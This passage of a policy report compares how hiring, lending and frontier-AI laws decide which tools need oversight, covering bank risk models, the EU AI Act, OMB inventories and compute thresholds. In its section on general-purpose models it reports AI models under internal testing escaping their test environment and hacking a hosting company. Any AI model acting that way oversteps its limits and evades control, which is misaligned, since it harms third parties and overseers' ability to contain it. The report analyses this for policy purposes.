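Wright and colleagues identify two ways an employer can avoid the trigger, one for each half of it. The employer can say that its tool doesn't use a covered technique, or that the tool doesn't substantially affect decisions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The study doesn't show which way employers used more, so it doesn't show which half of the trigger is easier to evade.

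The researchers would define the law's scope by a tool's purpose. The law would cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, so an employer could not evade it by changing how the tool is built or how its role is described. But a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant without giving a score might not be covered, so the wording would need to include recommendations as well.

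### What the state auditors found

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

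Those 17 potential violations are weak evidence that employers evade the trigger. They concerned matters such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the auditors, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the city wasn't testing whether the law covered companies that had published nothing.

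The Comptroller's findings about complaints are more relevant. A job seeker can hardly complain about a tool she doesn't know exists, and an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply won't tell her. Wright and colleagues thought the city had no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department accepted most of the recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. With so little checking, though, it would be unlikely to see such evidence.

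Public agencies have the same difficulty with their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City has been criticized for relying on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A longer list is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing from it.

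### Banks that shade their own risk estimates

Research on bank capital gives stronger evidence that organisations understate risk when their own figures determine their duties. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Under the older rules, regulators put loans into broad categories with fixed requirements. The Basel II standard, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The lower a bank's estimate of the probability that a borrower will default within a year, the less capital it needs for the loan.

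This isn't evasion of a trigger, because regulators already supervised the models and had to approve them. But a bank that estimates its own default risk is in much the same position as an owner who rates a tool's impact. Both make a forecast that is hard to disprove, and both face lighter requirements if the forecast is low.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the fact that German banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. A company might have loans from two banks, one in a portfolio under the new rules and the other in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default in the next year, but only the estimate made under the new rules affected the bank's capital requirement.

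For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital requirement put the risk at 1%, a bank whose estimate did would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%. At the median level of risk, the lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all the loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

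An honest mistake about the economy wouldn't explain why two estimates for the same company differed in this way. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, so they seem to have known that those loans were no safer. The gap was wider at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain.

But when an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate didn't change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply edited their figures. The understatement was worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new incentives changed how well the models worked, as in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The same thing could happen to impact ratings without anyone lying. An owner who knows that a "high" rating means months of review may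 stop looking once he has found a reason for "medium".

In the US, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared risk estimates from banks that had shares in the same large loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Banks with little capital put the probability of default up to one percentage point lower than banks with plenty did. The pattern was stronger for loans to privately held companies, where outsiders know less about the borrower and banks have more discretion.

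To test whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic lenders, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, and the pattern remained. They also found that the estimates from banks with little capital explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. They warn of the "perils of regulation premised on self-reporting" in the published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

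A third study is more relevant to triggers because it concerns a cut-off. New accounting rules made German banks' provisions for losses depend partly on whether the bank's own rating put a borrower above or below investment grade. *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) found that banks subject to the rules gave the same borrowers better ratings than other banks did.

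Not every bank does this. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often disagreed widely about the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Some of the disagreement between assessors is therefore noise. Banks have far more money at stake in a capital requirement than most organisations have in avoiding the review of a spreadsheet, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere, but it is probably in the same direction, especially where no supervisor checks the ratings.

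### Models that banks call tools

There is much less evidence that banks relabel models, and it comes mainly from people who work in the field. RiskSpan, which validates models for banks, reports that spreadsheet owners generally prefer to classify their work as a simple application or an end-user computing tool. Formal validation is expensive for the bank and takes up the owner's time. Risk managers, who don't bear those burdens, tend to prefer the label "model".

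RiskSpan earns money when a bank decides that a spreadsheet needs validation, so its account of reluctant owners deserves some caution. But it also argues against validating too much, because many minor findings can hide urgent ones. It suggests asking whether ten people who built the spreadsheet separately would all get exactly the same answer. They would for a mortgage repayment schedule, but not for a forecast of how much borrowers will still owe in a year, which depends on assumptions about defaults and early repayment.

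A spreadsheet that applies fixed rules to decide who is eligible for a loan isn't a model under RiskSpan's tests, so the bank's loan spreadsheet would avoid validation even if its owner were honest. RiskSpan does say that someone should review every spreadsheet that performs calculations, though less formally.

UK Finance's *When model and end user computing governance collide* describes how banks dealt with important applications that were "not quite" models. Banks often called these "tools" or "calculators" and put them under the rules for end-user computing. Many banks struggled to list these applications, which often far outnumbered their models. This shows that many applications can fall just outside the definition of a model, but not how often banks classified them that way to avoid review.

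No regulator appears to have published a count of models that banks relabelled. Supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so the lack of a count is weak evidence about how common the practice is. An inventory can also be incomplete for reasons other than evasion. The Federal Reserve OIG (2022), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that the Federal Reserve itself lacked a comprehensive inventory of its most important supervisory models. Many of the models the OIG examined had not gone through the required review, partly because the reviewing committee was short of resources.

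### The EU's exemption for minor roles

The EU AI Act gives companies an official exit from its high-risk rules and requires them to leave a record when they use it. Under Article 6(3), an AI system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions. The exemption applies if the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

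- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it;
- detect patterns in people's past decisions, or departures from those patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

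A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's finances, reliability or performance at work. In the loan example, the tree model and the language-model agent both evaluate applicants' finances, so the bank probably couldn't exempt them by saying that they play a minor part. A separate program that only sorted payslips into folders might qualify.

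The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the four conditions narrowly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains that a system that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a procedural task, because it makes a value judgement. Small differences in design can still matter. According to Data Protection Report (2026), software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications can be exempt, while software that works out the qualifications itself can't use that condition.

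A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into use, and show the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments kept this duty, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows, though Data Protection Report notes that they simplify what providers have to do. Entries about law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

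New York has nothing like this register. If an EU provider decides that its tool plays too small a part in hiring to be high-risk, researchers should be able to find that decision and question it. But the duty to register applies only to AI systems with a listed use. A bank that decides its regression scorecard isn't AI has nothing to register, so the EU will have a record of systems excluded by the use test but not of those excluded by the technique test. The register is still untested, because the high-risk rules for listed uses don't begin until December 2027.

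### Disclaimers, added humans and split systems

The draft guidelines also address several of the simpler ways to evade a consequence trigger, starting with disclaimers. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission says that a clause excluding high-risk uses isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, a vendor whose brochure showed a loan officer using the system to choose between applicants couldn't avoid high-risk classification by banning credit decisions in its terms of service.

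A customer may also ignore a limit that the vendor sincerely meant. If a bank buys a general tool and uses it for credit scoring, the bank can take on the provider's duties. Narrowing the stated purpose then moves responsibility to the bank instead of removing it.

Under the draft, as Data Protection Report explains, a high-risk system also stays high-risk when a person takes part in the decision. The Commission reasons that a tool for assessing borrowers has that purpose whether or not a loan officer approves each result. A provider can still use the person's role to support a claim that the tool does only preparatory work, but has to show that one of the four conditions applies.

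The Commission would also assess split systems as a whole if their parts have a joint purpose or their combined output materially influences a decision. Freshfields notes that this includes AI agents that coordinate with one another. Only a component that is truly separable and does purely procedural or preparatory work can be excluded. If the bank divided its tree model into three programs, they would probably count as one high-risk system.

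These are sensible answers, but they leave the first assessment to the provider. National authorities will have to compare what a company wrote with how people use its product. New York's experience suggests that they won't do this without staff and a plan for choosing which companies to check.

### California's test of replacement

In California, whether the rules apply depends much more on the human reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and the duties begin in January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing and lending. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency dropped this from the final version.

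An employer might try to take a hiring tool out of scope by adding a person who only confirms its output, but the EU guidelines rule this out. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

It can be hard to tell whether a person is reviewing a tool's decisions or merely approving them. A recruiter who approves 240 rejections in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read an application, let alone compare it with the tool's score. An investigator could see this if the employer kept time records. How often she overrules the tool is weaker evidence, because a good tool might be right nearly every time.

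California's approach does have the advantage of rewarding employers who give a competent person real control. Under the EU Act, doing so makes little difference to whether the high-risk duties apply. Wright and colleagues see a similar benefit in New York's exit, which may encourage employers to rely less on their tools. Whether that protects applicants depends on the reviewer. In Michigan, nearly half of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong.

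### One hiring tool under four laws

Suppose an employer uses a machine-learning tool to rank job applicants and gives its ranking more weight than anything else. The table shows whether each of three changes, made alone, would take the tool out of scope. The entries are interpretations, and those for the EU concern the high-risk rules.

| Change | New York City | EU | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
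| Replace it with a fixed formula that staff wrote | Probably | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Give its ranking less weight than the interview | Yes, unless it overrules other factors | No | No, unless its role becomes trivial | Only if a person really decides |
| Have a qualified manager review every case and decide | Not if the ranking still counts most | No | No | Yes |

No single change evades every law. Replacing the tool works where the law has a technique test, and an inspector couldn't call this false labeling, because the new formula is different. The risk of losing accuracy discourages employers from switching, but the law doesn't protect applicants if the new formula is worse. The other two changes work where the law depends on how much influence a tool has. They are easy if the employer makes them only on paper, and exposing that requires evidence of how its staff behave.

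No study appears to have measured how often organisations evade each kind of trigger, so any ranking must rest on indirect evidence. The research on banks suggests that estimates of risk are especially easy to distort. A consequence trigger based on such an estimate, or on words like "substantially", is probably easier to evade than a clear technical test. But a consequence trigger can avoid both. For example, a law could cover every tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer could escape it only by no longer using software to rank them. Such a law would also cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by typing speed, so lawmakers would have to keep its basic duties light.

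## Can an organisation rank its tools by impact?

A law can cover every tool used to rank job applicants without anyone estimating the tools' impact. But an organisation that wants to review its most important tools first has to compare the impact of tools that do very different jobs, such as a loan spreadsheet and a cash forecast. Before it can compare them, it has to find them all, which means knowing what counts as a tool. So a consequence trigger that relies on ratings still needs a definition of a tool, though it can be a loose one.

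A loose definition produces a long list. The Enron emails alone contained 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas. At ten minutes each, rating them would take about 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. Many would be copies or long out of use, but someone would have to open them to find out.

Starting from decisions can be quicker. According to the FDIC's 2005 article *Model Governance*, bank examiners usually checked the controls only on models they picked while examining a business activity that depended on them. A bank could likewise list its most important decisions, such as who gets a loan, and ask staff what they use to make each one. That would turn up the loan spreadsheet before anyone had to settle whether it was a model. The FDIC gives the example of a spreadsheet for estimating loan losses, which may not look like a model but feeds directly into the bank's financial statements.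 This approach misses tools whose importance nobody has noticed, such as the file that carried England's Covid-19 cases, so a wider search is still worth doing occasionally.

### From a list to a depth of review

Canada's guideline E-23 describes the usual sequence for rating models at banks and insurers. OSFI expects a firm to survey its departments periodically for new and changed models, including those from vendors. The firm gives each new model a provisional rating and enters it in the inventory if its inherent risk is more than negligible. The rating determines how often and how closely reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs, how senior its approver must be, and how soon the firm rates it again. A material change in the model's use or data should also prompt a new rating.

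Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian argue in *Model risk tiering* that banks should rate a model's inherent risk, as if nobody had checked the model. One reason they give is that the alternative is circular. If a bank lowered a model's rating because it had been well checked, the model would then get fewer checks, which would push its rating back up.

In its April 2026 guidance, the US Federal Reserve separates a model's inherent risk, which depends partly on its assumptions and data, from its materiality, which consists of exposure and purpose. A bank can often measure exposure. Purpose takes more judgement, though the Federal Reserve generally expects models that help meet regulatory requirements to rank higher.

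These ratings mostly measure what matters to the bank. Kiritz and colleagues report that most firms put general business uses, such as setting employees' pay, in the lowest-impact group, and that many put financial reporting in the highest. An error in the pay model could matter a great deal to the employees, though. A regulator concerned with harm to the public could borrow the banks' procedure but would have to change the questions.

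### Decision trees and scorecards

Kiritz and colleagues, who are consultants and former bank supervisors, found that few firms rank their models from first to last. Nearly all sort them into tiers, usually three or four, because a finer ranking would improve few decisions. Most use a scorecard to assign the tiers, and a few use a decision tree.

Their sample tree first places any model that doesn't measure risk, price or value in the low tier. It then separates the remaining models by whether the bank uses them for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting. Models with such a use are high-risk if their exposure exceeds a threshold and moderate otherwise. Those without one are moderate above the threshold and low below it.

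A scorecard adds up points instead. The sample scorecard gives separate weights to materiality, regulatory exposure, complexity and operation. A model with 80 points out of 100 goes into tier 1, the riskiest, and one with 50 goes into tier 2. Some uses override the total. One model in the example scores 59 but goes into tier 1 because the bank uses it to test whether it has enough capital to survive a crisis.

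The tree is easier to follow, but a single answer can decide the result. The owner of the bank's loan spreadsheet could say that it only subtracts and compares, and so doesn't measure risk. The tree would then put the spreadsheet in the low tier even if it determined the outcome of every loan application. A scorecard can account for differences of degree, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### Scoring the loan spreadsheet

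The scorecard below uses the sample's two thresholds and its formula for operation, but the other weights are invented. Exposure, purpose and complexity are each rated from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3, for example, earns three quarters of the maximum points. Any end-user computing tool gets half the points for operation, and the rest depend on the number of users, also rated from 1 to 4.

At first one manager uses the spreadsheet to prepare for meetings with a few applicants. Later the bank uses it to decide on all its unsecured consumer loans. The last column shows the decision-tree model from the loan example in a small trial where it affects no decisions.

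| Factor (maximum points) | Spreadsheet for preparing meetings | Spreadsheet that decides all loans | Tree model on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (40) | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Purpose (30) | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Complexity (20) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Operation (10) | 6.25 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Total | 28.75 | 85 | 38.75 |
| Tier | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The spreadsheet moves from the lowest tier to the highest even though nobody has changed a formula. If the bank rated it only when the manager built it, it would stay in tier 3. Some firms therefore rate each use of a model separately, though Kiritz and colleagues say it's more common to give a model one rating for all its uses.

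The result also depends on judgement. If the owner rates the purpose as 3 instead of 4, reasoning that the spreadsheet only guides loan officers, the total falls to 77.5 and the tool drops to tier 2. Changing the weights has an even larger effect. If exposure were worth 20 points and complexity 40, the spreadsheet that decides all loans would score 70 and the tree model on trial 53.75, so both would be in tier 2. People who disagree about whether technique or consequences should trigger oversight can therefore have the same disagreement about the weights.

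Firms mostly set the weights by expert judgement. According to Kiritz and colleagues, developers try different values until the tiers match existing ratings or seem reasonable. The resulting scorecard applies the experts' opinions more consistently, but matching those opinions doesn't show that they are right. Kiritz and colleagues do not report testing whether top-tier models later caused bigger losses, or how often two people would give the same model the same rating. They warn that staff interpret the questionnaires differently, and that firms find it surprisingly hard to estimate how much damage a model error could do.

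The tiers are also relative to each organisation's own tools. A bank with $1 billion in assets will set a lower exposure threshold than one with $1 trillion, because otherwise hardly any of its models would reach the top tier. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues consider a higher tier too broad if it holds more than 30–40% of the models. Relative tiers make sense for dividing up reviewers' time, but they would work badly as a legal trigger. A firm with mostly dangerous tools would have to rate some of them as moderate to keep the top tier small, and a firm with only harmless tools would still have a top tier.

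### The workload at banks

Kiritz and colleagues describe a financial institution that validated every model to the same high standard. Its validators couldn't keep up, and the delays held back the business. The institution had no ranking of its models, so it tried to reduce the workload by adopting a technique trigger that would exclude all models that weren't statistical. This got it into trouble with supervisors over judgement-based models for detecting money laundering and for stress testing. Other firms reportedly failed to validate simple but very risky models properly.

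Industry surveys give some idea of how many models there are to rate. RMA's *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) covers 53 financial firms surveyed in late 2022. Larger firms had more models, and the median firm had two model developers for every validator. In a later edition with 100 respondents, RMA (2024) found an average of 175 quantitative models per bank, with the largest banks pulling the average up. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Deloitte (2025) found averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium and 365 at large. Risk.net's *Model Risk* (2026) covers 44 banks, some with fewer than 75 models and one with at least 2,500.

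Even these counts are incomplete, because at one bank in four, according to Deloitte, the formal inventory covers less than 75% of the models. The percentages must be rough, since a bank that hasn't found all its models can't know how many are missing.

The banks in RMA's 2024 survey split their models almost evenly between high, moderate and low risk, so about a third were in the top tier, close to the limit that Kiritz and colleagues suggest. Half of the banks validated their high-risk models every two years, and just over half validated moderate ones every three years and low-risk ones every five. A bank with 175 models that followed this pattern would do about 60 validations a year, 12 of them on low-risk models. Dropping those 12 would cut validations by a fifth, and the work probably by less than that.

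The lighter annual reviews are a better target for savings. More than 80% of the banks formally reviewed their moderate and low-risk models every year. If the bank with 175 models did so, a third of its annual reviews would be of low-risk models. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks told Risk.net they were spending scarce resources validating models of limited importance. They have an interest in lighter rules, but the staff shortage seems real. The largest banks in RMA's survey had an average of 115 people validating models and said they needed 18 more.

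Some banks had already cut back before the US guidance changed. The survey's 2026 edition, published under the association's new name (ProSight, 2026), found that about 30% of institutions never validated their lowest-risk models. Only 62% searched the whole organisation for new models every year, and a model missing from the inventory gets no rating.

An entry in an inventory doesn't guarantee a review either. The share of institutions that list AI systems separately from other models rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026, though some of the rise may be because a different set of institutions responded. When asked about AI systems in a separate inventory, 42% of respondents said they never validated them and 38% said they did so only sometimes.

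### "High-impact" uses in the US government

US federal agencies list uses of AI rather than tools, so a model with two jobs can have two entries and two ratings. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use as high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety or access to credit. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, have someone who didn't develop the system review that assessment, and let people appeal where appropriate. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

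OMB reduces the guesswork by listing 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on loans and benefits. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons.

Only AI tools are ranked by impact. OMB excludes software that follows only human-written rules, but it also says that no system is too simple to count as AI. An agency that made loans would therefore probably have to list a regression scorecard but not the manager's spreadsheet.

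Even with this limit, OMB found a complete list impractical. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including summarising long reports and generating code. A high-impact use still needs its own entry, so someone has to notice when an ordinary use becomes high-impact. For example, if an official refused a benefit after reading only an AI summary of the claim, the summary could well be a principal basis for the refusal.

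The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. Changes in the total are hard to interpret. GovExec reports 105% growth since 2024 and Brookings reports 69%, because they use different 2024 totals. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that the increase came from new reporting rules, not a major change in its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

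The ratings depend heavily on the words "principal basis". Agencies decided that 110 uses in the presumed categories were not high-impact, and many explained that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover more tools but give officials less to argue about.

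Brookings also matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including tools that sort threats at FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained a label. Brookings contrasts the new "principal basis" test with an earlier one that covered AI able to "control or significantly influence" outcomes. But according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Biden administration's memorandum also used "principal basis" to define AI that affects rights, so the change in wording may explain less of the change in labels than it seems to.

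Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop reports that around then several agencies added detail to their inventories and some removed high-impact labels. A late change may be an honest correction, but outsiders often can't check. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text".

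Officials are still working out what the test means. In August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, applied it to hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. The office concluded that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision, but it's hard to tell from an inventory whether one does. A month later the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

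### Unassessed systems in the Netherlands

The Dutch government had far fewer systems to rate and still hadn't assessed most of them. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They named 433 systems, and 88% of the organisations used no more than three each. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and for 35% of those in use, they didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms, which the government set up after a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud.

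The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk. Many of those ratings may be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes. But one organisation, quoted in the court's slides (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), hadn't yet done "the actual classification". In the meantime it had rated simple AI, and AI with no effect outside the organisation, as minimal risk, and advanced image and text processing as limited risk. It expected to change some of these ratings later. The organisation was partly using technique as a substitute for consequences, which no one had yet studied.

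The auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet extra conditions. DutchNews (2024) reports that Ewout Irrgang of the audit office told a broadcaster there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". The audit is good evidence that assessments were missing, but weaker evidence that organisations deliberately understated risk, because the auditors didn't publish a count of systems rated too low.

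### Small tools that share an input

An organisation can rate every tool correctly and still overlook a serious risk, because several tools may fail together. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, and to look for shared data, assumptions and methods.

Suppose a bank treats a tool as material if it affects at least $50 million of loans a year. It has 40 small spreadsheets that each affect $5 million, so it correctly rates them all immaterial. But all 40 take local rents from the same file. If someone pastes last decade's rents into that file, the spreadsheets will overstate what applicants can afford on $200 million of loans, four times the threshold.

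The average number of failures doesn't reveal this danger. If each spreadsheet had its own source of rents, with a 2% chance of a bad error each year, the bank should expect 0.8 failures a year (40 × 0.02), and the chance of five or more in the same year would be only about 0.1%. With one shared file and the same 2% chance of error, the expected number is still 0.8, but there is a 2% chance each year that all 40 fail at once.

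To find such a risk, the bank has to record where each tool gets its data. It can then rate the rent file as a tool, with the combined exposure of everything that depends on it. Kiritz and colleagues' sample scorecard partly does this by giving extra points to models that feed other models, but a plain data file would get those points only if somebody had listed it.

A short inventory makes the problem harder to see. Under Canada's guideline, a bank could leave all 40 spreadsheets out of the inventory because each poses negligible risk. OSFI expects firms to track such exemptions, though, so the bank could record each exempt tool's data sources along with the exemption. Under the US guidance, the spreadsheets may not count as models, and the bank would have to find the shared file through its general risk management.

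## Can consequences be known in advance? General-purpose models

Unlike a bank with a loan spreadsheet, a company that trains a large language model can't know what customers will use it for. Soon after release, they may use it to draft emails, assess loan applicants or search software for security flaws.

For many uses this doesn't matter. A bank that builds a lending agent on the model knows it is making loans, so a list of decisions like Colorado's can cover the agent, even though the US guidance on bank models leaves it out. The difficult cases are harms that nobody will report in advance, or that happen before there is any use to report.

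### Where a test of use comes too late

A consequence trigger works only if somebody knows how the AI will be used and will disclose it. Banks usually disclose their uses, because supervisors can punish them for hiding a tool. A person who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon won't disclose that in an impact assessment, so any oversight has to apply to the developer first.

A model can also do harm while only its developer is using it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. A trigger based on where a model is deployed would have missed OpenAI's models, because the company had not yet deployed them.

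Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies other people make, even if a review later finds that the model is dangerous. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without telling anyone.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's Senate Bill 53, the 2025 law that followed the vetoed Senate Bill 1047, is meant to ease this dilemma for lawmakers by making developers disclose evidence about risks. Such a law needs a trigger that works before the evidence exists. This is a stronger argument for technique triggers than opacity is, because a developer knows about a training run months before anyone knows how people will use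 the resulting model.

### How to count training compute

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the number of training operations as about 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold and about a quarter of California's.

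A developer can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers used compute as a stand-in for capability because of research on scaling. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, by about 11% for each tenfold increase if developers use the compute efficiently. Models with lower error could also do more, although nobody could predict exactly which abilities would appear. Developers could therefore roughly forecast a model's capability before training it, based on the compute they planned to use.

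### The thresholds in three laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into law.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
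| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Training that counts | All work meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The original run plus later training or fine-tuning |
| A model below the threshold | The Commission can still designate it | Not covered | Not covered |
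| Who has the heaviest duties | Any provider of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue of about $500 million or more |

The EU's figure only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that justify extra duties, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. The Commission can also change the figure without new legislation.

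California's threshold is more rigid. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour technical and financial tests over forecasts of harm.

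The original December 2025 version of New York's law covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to A&O Shearman. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended definition contains only the compute test, as summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a test of the developer's computing with California's revenue test.

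Because all three laws count later training, a developer can't avoid a threshold by stopping the first run early. If it uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered in both states. Davis Polk confirms that New York counts later training the same way California does.

The laws differ in how they count training done by another company. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. In California, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so the start-up has no duties. SB 1047 would have covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly. In the EU, the Commission's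 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models generally treat a company as a new provider if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The start-up is far below both the SB 1047 and EU thresholds, although 10^24 operations may be plenty to remove a model's safeguards.

Distillation leaves another gap. The EU counts the operations that produce synthetic training data, but California's definition doesn't mention them. A small model trained on a large one's answers could therefore fall much further below California's threshold than its abilities suggest.

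### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the main defence of compute thresholds. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can help to verify it. A threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. A high threshold spares small companies, which can't afford that much compute. But they recommended using compute only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look, not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a developer must adopt.

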